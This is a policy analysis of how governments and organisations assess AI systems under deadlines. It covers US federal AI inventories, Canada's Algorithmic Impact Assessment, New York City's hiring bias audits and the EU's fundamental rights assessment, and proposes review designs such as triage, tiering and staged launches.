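| Unfinished | NASA, which had not completed an independent review; State, which gave no appeal process for two uses; EPA, for its one deployed use |
| Silent | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services (HHS), Justice and DHS, which neither replied nor updated their inventories |

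The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration listed no high-impact uses of AI, so by their own account they had little to do before the deadline.

Some official statements were more positive than the agencies' inventories. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed monitoring as still in progress. Under the memo, NASA should have stopped using the system or waived the missing requirements.

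It is hard to tell how often the threat of a shutdown made agencies do the work. VA's four withdrawn uses are the most promising evidence. A VA spokesman told Military Times that the department discontinues any use it can't bring into compliance, but the inventory doesn't list reasons for individual retirements. Labor said it had paused or discontinued uses that failed, but didn't name any.

### Homeland Security's late update

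DHS published its update in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department filled in most of the missing safeguard information but also moved several tools out of the scope of the rules.

Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard answers it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been operating since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress". Both entries are now less informative than they were before the deadline.

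Other changes were improvements. DHS reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE added the vendor, risks and safeguards for a translation tool used in immigration interviews. But the new entry also showed that ICE had been using the tool since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely immigrants awaiting a decision were to abscond. ICE has not published a reason. If it dropped the score because nobody could show that it worked, the deadline did some good, but it could equally have been a routine replacement.

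In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) still argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even minimal standards of openness. Inadequate checking may be part of the problem. GAO recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of its inventory entries, and DHS agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open.

### What the inventories contain

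Most of the impact assessments are not public, so outsiders have to rely on the inventories. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets nine compliance questions for each high-impact use in full operation. Seven are multiple choice, one is a list of boxes to tick, and one asks the agency to describe the potential impacts and how staff identified them.

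VA's 90 uses therefore required 810 answers, and staff chose 630 of them from a menu. Identical menu answers would be poor evidence of copying, because two careful assessments would both produce a "yes". Only the 90 written answers let staff show that they thought about a particular system.

Some of VA's written answers are similar. Military Times found that for several health care AI systems, VA wrote that inaccurate outputs could affect care or operations if nobody caught them, and that staff training and oversight reduced the risk. That is true of almost any medical software. For a tool that helps doctors read colonoscopies, a more useful answer would give the share of growths the tool misses and the patients in whom it misses them most often. Other entries in the inventory did include accuracy figures or test results.

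AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts agencies' answers across the whole government. It uses OMB's combined file, which lists 445 high-impact uses, and sorts each agency's wording into a few standard answers. The count covers the eight questions with fixed answers but not the one that asks for a written answer.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
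| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Staff training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Consultation | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

Agencies have to answer the questions only for uses in full operation, and many of the 445 are still in development or pilots, so the blanks are less serious than they look. Among the roughly 127 uses with answers, "in progress" was the most common answer to each of the eight questions, making up 61% to 71% of responses.

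The file was last updated on 14 April, according to Government Executive (2026), but it may not include VA's changes. No safeguard is marked as in place for more than 47 uses, so either the file contains VA's older answers or VA answered something short of "yes" in many of its 90 entries. If the answers are the older ones, the table describes the position before the deadline and can't show how many agencies met it.

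The clearest repeated wording is in the reasons for not calling a use high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* quotes HHS's explanations for two tools, one that handles notices about parents separated from their children and one that handles reports about the safety of children released from government care. Both explanations begin "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from" and end with wording close to OMB's definition of high-impact AI. FedScoop reported that DHS used nearly the same ending for an address tool made by Palantir.

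Both HHS tools may do little more than extract data. Copying a legal definition is harmless, but it gives only a conclusion, without the reasons for it. The important fact about the second tool is whether staff use it to choose which child's report to read first. In 2024 HHS said that a very similar tool would recommend priorities. The new entry doesn't mention this, so a reader can't tell whether HHS dropped the function or only stopped describing it.

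Some of the agencies' compliance plans, which were due in September 2025, also reuse old text. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans. Three of them, from the Energy Department, VA and the General Services Administration, describe obstacles to using AI in nearly the same words as the year before, though the obstacles may well have been the same.

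### What a completed form proves

GAO officials told Military Times that the central principle of oversight should be "Show me, don't just tell me," but a "yes" in the impact assessment field shows only that an official reported a finished assessment. The form doesn't record who wrote the assessment, what it found or whether anything changed as a result. It also doesn't record how long the assessment took, so one that took three months would look the same as one that took an afternoon.

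The Justice Department's inspector general found gaps by checking the privacy documents themselves. An auditor could do the same for AI by asking for a random sample of VA's 90 assessments, with the test results and the reviewer's comments.

VA may even be publishing less detail than before. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA's 2024 inventory had explained more about how it protected veterans (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). She acknowledged that VA might be taking the same care but publishing less about it.

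The form also covers only the uses that an agency has labelled high-impact. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general chatbots that VA staff could use with patient information. Of the 135 prompts in an internal shared library, 79 were clinical, most often for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care. VA had labelled a dedicated tool for writing clinical notes as high-impact, but not the chatbots, which its leaders compared to search engines. The inspector general recommended assessing the chatbots as high-impact, and VA agreed. VA could therefore report every required field as complete even though staff were using unassessed tools for much the same work.

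### Correction or escape?

An agency that wrongly labels a harmless tool high-impact loses time it could spend on a dangerous one, so some reclassification is useful. The two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge are general office assistants, and the Department of Energy may have been right to remove their high-impact label, though it didn't answer FedScoop's questions. The VA chatbots show that whether a general assistant is high-impact depends on how staff use it.

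The overall numbers don't suggest that agencies avoided the high-impact label on a large scale. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, down from roughly 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier. But the inventory grew by nearly 70%, so their number rose from about 340 to 445. NASA added about 400 entries, mostly research, which helped lower the percentage. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they weren't. Including those would bring the share to about 15%.

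The argument that agencies reclassified tools to escape safeguards rests on individual decisions. Energy and the EPA relabelled tools around the deadline, when doing so removed the need for safeguards, and DHS downgraded the border identity tool without explanation. HHS has nearly 450 uses but calls only two high-impact, and neither is in full operation. In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed to classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

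Many of these decisions depend on the meaning of "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that using AI to evaluate applicants usually isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the AI's logic, the official's own judgement is the basis for the decision. OPM's chief information officer said agencies had been "overly cautious". Anex-Ries welcomed the clarity but objected that an AI recommendation about a candidate will often strongly influence the outcome.

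OPM's argument works if the official reaches an independent judgement, but not if the AI's output affects people before anyone reviews it. In the city, an investigator looks into every flagged claim, so the software might count as low-risk under OPM's reasoning. But the city suspends payment during the investigation, so a family could miss its rent solely because of the software's ranking.

### Who is left to check

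Independent review also requires staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department technology official, said that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with strict limits and monitoring. This is one official's opinion, and a Customs and Border Protection adviser at the same event defended human oversight. HealthLeaders reports that HHS also has thousands fewer staff than a year earlier.

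Langevin adds that some chief AI officers have their own technical staff, while others do the job alongside unrelated duties. Small agencies may struggle even to set up a review process.

Staff cuts can also undermine decisions that were reasonable when officials made them. An agency might decide that a hiring tool isn't high-impact because a specialist reads every application, then lose the specialist. The memo requires chief AI officers to recertify waivers every year. They may also reconsider a decision like the one about the hiring tool, but the memo sets no deadline for doing so.

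## Algorithmic assessment rules in Canada, New York City and the European Union

The US memo set one deadline for every agency. Canada, New York City and the European Union also require assessments of automated systems, but they set their deadlines differently. These differences make it possible to check whether weak assessments occur only under short deadlines.

| | Canada | New York City | European Union |
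|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Federal departments that automate decisions | Employers that use software to screen applicants or staff | Certain organisations that use high-risk AI |
| Time limit | Before each system goes into use | 5 July 2023, then once a year | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 |
| Where the result goes | A government website | The employer's own website | A regulator, the market surveillance authority |

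### How the Canadian form produces a score

Departments fill in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) online. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce the risks. An earlier version had 51 and 34, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the officials in charge call the form a work in progress.

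Answers to the risk questions add points to a "raw impact score", up to a maximum of 169. The table shows the official maximum for each part of the form alongside made-up scores for the invented city's benefits software.

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum | Benefits software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
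| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The software scored 90 points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III ("high impact"). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75% and Level IV covers anything higher. Some requirements, such as peer review and human involvement in decisions, get stricter as the level rises.

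The mitigation answers earn up to 77 points on a separate scale. A department that earns at least 62 of them (80%) can take 15% off its raw score. That would cut the software's score from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and move it down to Level II. A manager with 61 points would get no deduction, and so would have a strong reason to find one more safeguard to claim. This may not be hard, since the form gave credit for having a procedure without specifying its contents, as a student in Johnson and Heidari's classroom test noticed.

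The instructions for unknown answers matter more to an assessor in a hurry. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the department should pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions, it can make software look safer the less time a manager spends investigating it. A manager who hadn't found out where the vendor's data came from would score the software as if the answer were reassuring. Losing six points this way would lower the score from 90 to 84, just under 50%, and put the software in Level II.

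The timetable should catch some of these gaps. Departments should complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, when they check that the answers match what they built. They then publish the second version and review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine learning system that helps staff decide which employment insurance claims to work on. Officers still recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. On an earlier version of the form, the system got 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. The mitigation score earned no deduction, but the risk score alone put the system at Level I. At this low level, the form required no peer review, no analysis of effects on different groups and no notice to the public.

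### How many Canadian assessments exist, and when they appear

Compliance looked poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself.

More assessments have appeared since. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes one that Veterans Affairs Canada released in December 2022 for a mental health benefit, and one for the part of the ArriveCAN travel app that recognised proof of vaccination. The portal lists assessments individually among other government records, and the secretariat's page about the tool gives neither a running total nor the number of systems that should have one, so the share of systems covered is unknown.

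Researchers also can't easily tell how late an assessment is, because the portal lists the date a department released it but not the date the system went live. An assessment released in December 2022 could have been on time for a system launched in January 2023 or eight months late for one launched in April 2022. Researchers would have to find each launch date separately.

There is also little evidence on quality. Research Money reports criticism that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. Both criticisms are about the design of the form, so they would apply however long a department took to fill it in.

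Comparing the design-phase and launch versions of each assessment would be more informative. If a department's answers changed a lot between the two, the department had learned something in that time. But departments only have to publish the final version, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or select people for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell applicants that they use the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

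The audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower than an impact assessment, because it consists mainly of one calculation, the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (24%). The impact ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can still comply if it publishes the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

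New York City enacted its algorithmic assessment law in late 2021 and delayed it twice while officials wrote the detailed rules. Employers therefore had about a year and a half before it took effect in July 2023.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. In the autumn of 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

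The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. Students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. They often struggled to find the documents, so there may have been a few more than they found.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's rules cover hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, such as a manager's opinion. Employers judge this for themselves and don't have to tell anyone what they decide. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit.

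A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, is still looking for an auditor, or has done an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether it has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, which may be a success for the law.

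US agencies have similar discretion over what counts as high-impact AI, but outsiders can see some of their reasons, whereas New York employers don't have to publish theirs.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one that continues. *Null Compliance* points out that a federal discrimination case could cost far more, and that a published audit with low ratios would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Auditors told researchers on a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

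The ratios that employers did publish fit this explanation. Only nine of 386 were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study thought that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer had removed an audit with two low results before the students began searching, but it may have done so because it had stopped using the software.

### What the published audits contain

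For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports they found, some from software vendors, contained 116 separate audits.

The rules let auditors use "test data" when there is too little real data for a reliable result, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor created applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will be about equal across groups, so such an audit cannot show how the software affects real people.

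Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most of them. This can greatly change the impact ratio. Suppose 100 people from one group apply and 45 advance, while half of the applicants from the most successful group advance. The impact ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. Now suppose the software also scored 50 people of unknown race. If all of them belonged to the first group and none advanced, its rate would be 45 out of 150, and its ratio 0.6. If all of them advanced, the ratio would be nearly 1.3.

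Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published results and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This assumes that the unknown applicants all come from a single group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

They also found that several employers using the same vendor's tool had apparently published the same results. The rules allow employers to pool their data, so this may be legal, but readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from a given employer.

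Of the audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This may be consistent with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because a typical audit reports many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The later study also covered another year of audits.

### Checking the audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

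Timko and Schmidt give a second account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, one of the firms that most often carry out these bias audits, so they have an interest in the subject. They explain that the possible violations, which the department hadn't fully investigated, concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful employers.

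Neither account mentions a time limit on the department's reviews. The comptroller faulted reviewers for not using the department's own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. Their work was close to a checkbox review, although they could have taken longer. The department cited limited resources, which may also explain why it mostly waited for complaints.

The complaints were a poor guide to compliance. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. *Null Compliance* had said that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

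The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including checks that employers repeat their audits each year. It declined to set up a way of finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but doesn't mention any employer being penalised over an audit.

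### The European Union's assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe:

- how they will use it, for how long and how often
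- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Organisations must then send the results to the market surveillance authority and update them if anything changes. They can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case. A European version of the city would probably have to assess its benefits software this way. The article's questions about particular groups would lead the manager to think about families with irregular wages, but the article doesn't require a comparison with other ways of catching fraud.

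The duty would have applied from 2 August 2026, two years after the act came into force, but EU legislators postponed it by 16 months. The main argument for the delay was that technical standards and official forms weren't ready. The timing of the official template supports this. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft on 16 November 2026, more than three months after the original date. Organisations must use the template once it is final, so under the old timetable many would have written an assessment in their own format and then had to redo it. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time.

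The argument against the postponement is that people lose a protection for 16 months while organisations keep using the systems. Data protection law still applies in the meantime, but a data protection impact assessment starts from personal data and might not cover everything that Article 27 does. The postponement is also unfair to organisations that paid to prepare early, and it may encourage others to wait for the next one. Organisations may also waste some of the extra time by starting late.

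The postponement gives organisations much less than 16 months of useful time. The public can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027, and the Commission will then need to revise it. Even if it finished immediately, organisations would have the final template for only ten and a half months before the duty applies. A cautious organisation could start earlier by collecting facts that any version is likely to require, such as the vendor's test results.

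There is no good evidence yet on whether organisations are using the extra time. *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance* (Bartoletti, 2026) advises them to, but doesn't show what they have done. The Commission invited organisations to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their own systems. The tests should show which questions people can't answer, though volunteers are probably better prepared than most organisations.

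### Weak work with time to spare

New York is the closest to a test of whether long notice is enough to produce good assessments, because employers had a year and a half to prepare, including two delays. Most employers in the Cornell sample published nothing, and many of the published audits were poor. But the city issued its final rules only in April 2023, so an employer that waited for them had about three months. US agencies had a similar problem with their privacy assessments in 2003.

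If a rushed start had caused the problems, the 2024 reports should have been better, because employers and auditors had done the work once and had had a year to collect real data. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 reports to match 13 of the 25 from 2023. Almost all of the 13 used the same auditor and the same type of data, real or invented, as before, and some appeared to use data from the same period. They didn't score the quality of the two rounds, and 13 reports is a small number, but there is little sign of improvement.

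The 12 reports with no follow-up don't all indicate a missed deadline. An employer that published its first audit in December 2023 still had a month left when the researchers stopped collecting data, and others may have stopped using the software.

New York's record is therefore good evidence that assessments can be poor even without much time pressure. Employers' freedom to exempt themselves, the legal risk of publishing and the city's weak checks explain more of the record than haste does. The record is not evidence that shorter deadlines are harmless, because no comparable group of employers had less time. An employer with three weeks to find an auditor might have done even worse, or decided even more readily that the law didn't apply.

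The European trial could provide a better test. The Commission could randomly assign volunteers either two weeks or two months to complete the draft template, then have experts score the results without knowing which deadline each volunteer had. This would give it direct evidence of how deadlines affect the quality of AI assessments.

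## Assessment designs that keep scrutiny when time is short

As New York's hiring audits showed, more time alone won't produce good assessments. How an organisation uses its time and what happens if that time runs out also matter. Eight designs could help with one or the other. Hardly anyone has tested them on AI assessments, so most of the evidence comes from drugs, patents and official analyses.

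### Spending the hours on the worst harms

In the made-up search calculation, an assessor with 18 hours spends 12 of them on a form and has six left to look for six hazards. Suppose two are grave, such as an honest family missing its rent, and four are minor, such as a confusing letter. Finding a grave hazard earns 10 points and a minor one 1, so finding all six earns 24.

An assessor who spends an hour on each hazard has a 9.5% chance of finding each one and scores 2.3 points on average. With triage, the assessor spends three hours on each grave hazard and none on the others, which raises the chance of finding each grave hazard to 26% and the average score to 5.2 points. Under this formula, an assessor with more time should keep working on the grave hazards until each has had 23 hours.

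The gain depends on the assessor sorting the hazards correctly before knowing much about them. If the assessor mistakes a grave hazard for a minor one, a less serious hazard takes its place at the top of the list.

| How the assessor uses six hours | Points if the sorting is right | Points with one grave hazard mislabelled | Points with both mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour on each hazard | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
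| All six on the two labelled grave | 5.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Four on the two labelled grave, two on the rest | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Triage needs only a little skill at sorting to be worthwhile, because an assessor who picked two hazards at random would average 2.1 points, barely worse than the even spread. Keeping two hours back for the remaining hazards rarely improves the average result. It suits people who care more about avoiding the worst result, and a city choosing between software and families' rent might well be in that position. Sorting also takes time, and spending an hour on it would cut the 5.2 points to 4.4.

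In the experiments, hurried auditors didn't reliably maintain their scrutiny of the riskiest accounts, so the manager should rank the hazards in writing on the first day, and someone who doesn't want the software should check the ranking. Several US agencies relabelled AI tools as not high-impact around the April 2026 deadline, and Canada's form gives an unknown risk the lowest score. A safer rule would treat an unknown hazard as serious until someone has investigated it, though this would mean spending some hours on hazards that turn out to be trivial.

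### Doing the common part once

In a practice called tiering, US environmental agencies sometimes write one broad "programmatic" review for a whole type of project, then a short review for each site that covers only what the broad review left open. The city could do the same if three of its nine systems came from one vendor.

Suppose each of the three systems has six hazards, and four of these, such as weak passwords, are the same in all three. With 18 hours for each system, three separate assessments would find 4.7 of the 18 hazards on average. If the city pooled the 54 hours, it could spend six on each shared hazard and five on each of the others. Every hazard would get more time than before, and the city would find 7.8 on average.

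The closest thing to a test of such designs comes from patents. Frakes and Wasserman found that losing time harmed examiners' decisions less when they could see the European office's search results. Existing work may similarly help people who assess AI models. After two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that it was a low-risk incremental improvement. METR could rely on its earlier evaluation of a similar model, which had already considered the possible effects of further small improvements.

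Tiering can save time, but it can also spread mistakes. If the assessor misses a hazard in the shared part, all three systems go live with it. The shared part may also not fit the new case, as happened when the Bureau of Land Management approved a Nevada data centre based on a review of a solar plant. The shared part should therefore begin by listing the conditions a new system must meet before anyone can rely on the shared part for it. For the benefits software, one condition would be that the vendor tested it on working-age claimants.

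Someone also has to write the shared part of the assessment before the deadline rush and keep it current. Under the 2023 changes to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), agencies can rely on a programmatic review for five years before they must re-evaluate it, unless circumstances change substantially. Five years would be far too long for software that a vendor updates every month.

### Making an unfinished review stop the launch

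Under a default of refusal or delay, an organisation can't use a system until someone has finished reviewing it. The best argument for this is that patent examiners, who work under a default of approval, granted weaker patents when they had less time. A default of refusal also puts the burden of proof on the people who want the approval, and they hold most of the facts.

A refusal is weaker if the applicant can try again. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, explain that a rejected applicant in the United States can always restart the process, for a fee well below what the review costs the office. These repeat filings made up more than 40% of the backlog. The quickest way to clear them is to grant the patent, and their research suggests that the office granted more patents as its backlog and financial problems grew.

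The benefits director could wear down the city's privacy officer in the same way, by sending back the same assessment every Monday. Requiring new evidence in each new submission would help. The FDA ties extra time to new evidence by moving its deadline back three months when a company submits a major amendment. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016), which the FDA commissioned, found that drugs with such an amendment were more likely to be approved in the first round of review.

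Some AI companies set a similar default for themselves. OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model like GPT-6 Astra behaves as intended before staff use it internally. A company can relax a rule it sets for itself, just as chief AI officers at US agencies can waive the federal requirements.

Managers can use the harm a delay would cause as an argument for skipping the review. The city's contract for the old system ends on 1 April, so stopping the new one could leave no fraud checks in place. Before the review starts, the city should negotiate the right to extend the old contract by a few months. Otherwise, the director will probably overrule the default the first time it applies.

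### Giving reviewers their own staff, money and voice

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, an independent foundation, has reviewed environmental assessments since the 1980s. It brings in outside experts for each project, checks whether the assessment contains the information needed for the decision, and publishes its advice. The public authority can still approve a project that the commission has criticized, but the criticism is public. A city with two people who can assess AI couldn't run a similar body, but a state could run one for all its cities.

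Conover and Ellig proposed something similar for the analyses of federal rules, after finding that the White House office couldn't credibly hold back rules the president wanted. They suggested having the Congressional Budget Office or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which both work for Congress, review the analyses if given clear powers and enough staff. Nobody has compared analyses with and without such a reviewer.

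How a reviewer is funded can also affect its decisions. According to Frakes and Wasserman, examining a patent application cost about $4,200 on average in 2016, but a large company paid only $1,600. The Patent Office got more than half of its patent budget from fees it collected only after granting a patent, and it granted more patents when its income fell short. Frakes and Wasserman would raise the examination fee to the full cost and abolish the fee for issuing a patent. By the same logic, the city shouldn't pay its privacy officer out of the fraud software's savings.

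Reviewers need several kinds of independence, as METR's work shows. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR (2026) says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

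METR's terms with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were better in one respect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but can't judge it for themselves.

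An independent review can also come too late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the report, then a revised version it received on 3 March. Two rounds of review can improve a report, but people had been using the model for about a month by the time METR received the revision.

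### Starting before the file is complete

A reviewer who first sees an assessment near the deadline can only accept it or send it back. The FDA changed its process in October 2012 to avoid this. For new kinds of drug, it added a discussion with the company halfway through the review and another towards the end. It also began counting the review period 60 days after the application arrived, which gave reviewers two more months.

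Eastern Research Group compared 171 applications under the new process with 219 from the previous five years. The share approved in the first round rose from 54.8% to 79.5%. The increase was statistically significant for both priority and standard drugs, so a change in the mix of the two can't explain it. Reviews of approved priority drugs took longer, but by less than the extra two months.

A higher approval rate would be worrying if reviewers had become more lenient. The evaluation covered approvals, timing and opinions of the process, but not later safety problems. Companies often fixed their applications under the old process too, which is some reason for optimism. Of 64 applications that had been through a second round, 48 won approval. The new process may mostly have moved the same repairs into the first round, though Eastern Research Group warns that it is too early to compare final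 approval rates.

The change may also matter less than the first figures suggest. The FDA reports a first-round approval rate of 56% for standard applications filed in fiscal year 2023. The 79.5% rate includes priority drugs, which are approved in the first round more often, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Under its commitments to industry, the FDA still counts the ten months for a standard review from the 60-day mark.

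Contact and the time allowed for review both increased in 2012, so the study can't separate their effects. Most reviewers thought the extra work was manageable, but the meetings took effort away from the review, and some feared that any further duties would lead to missed deadlines or less thorough work. A regulator that adds meetings without adding weeks or staff could easily make reviews worse.

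Regulators went further with Covid-19 vaccines. In a *rolling review*, the company submits each batch of data when it is ready, before filing a full application. The European Medicines Agency began a rolling review of the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine on 6 October 2020, received the formal application around 1 December and recommended approval on 21 December. The last stage took three weeks because the agency had already spent eight weeks reviewing the earlier data. The agency also gave the vaccine priority over other work, which a small office can't do for every case. In Eastern Research Group's study, drugs with rolling review won first-round approval more often than others, but the difference may have been due to chance.

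In the city, the manager would forward the vendor's test results to the privacy officer on the day they arrived. The officer would notice in the second week, instead of on the last day, that the claimants in the test were mostly pensioners. An officer who has worked with the manager for weeks may start to feel responsible for the project, so a colleague who hasn't been involved could read the final version.

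### Launching small, with a date for a second look

Cohen and colleagues, who found more safety problems in drugs that regulators approved in December, suggested two ways to undo the effects of a rush. One is a "holding tank", where drugs approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, would not go on sale at once. Regulators would look at them again shortly afterwards, for example in early January. The other is to cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. If December had its usual 18.64% of the year's approvals, the cap would push about a fifth of December's approvals into the new year.

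Neither idea has been tried, and Cohen and colleagues call them imperfect. The advantage of the holding tank is that the second review happens before anyone takes the drug. Its weakness is that reviewers would be checking their own decisions, with a lighter workload but no new evidence.

A limited launch produces new evidence because people start using the system, and its size determines what the organisation can learn. Suppose the city used the software on 4,000 of its 40,000 households and it flagged 200 of them. If one in 100 flagged households includes a seasonal worker with an honest claim, the city would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one such case. If the software flagged only 50 households, the chance would be 40%.

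The time between stages also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days. A few days may be enough to find a crash or a crude way round a safeguard, but the city would need longer, because a family might take a month to learn why its payment had stopped and another month to appeal.

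The city could reduce the harm by first having the software rank every claim without showing investigators the ranking. Staff could then compare the ranking with what the investigators found. This costs some money and delays any benefit, but no family loses a payment because of the ranking.

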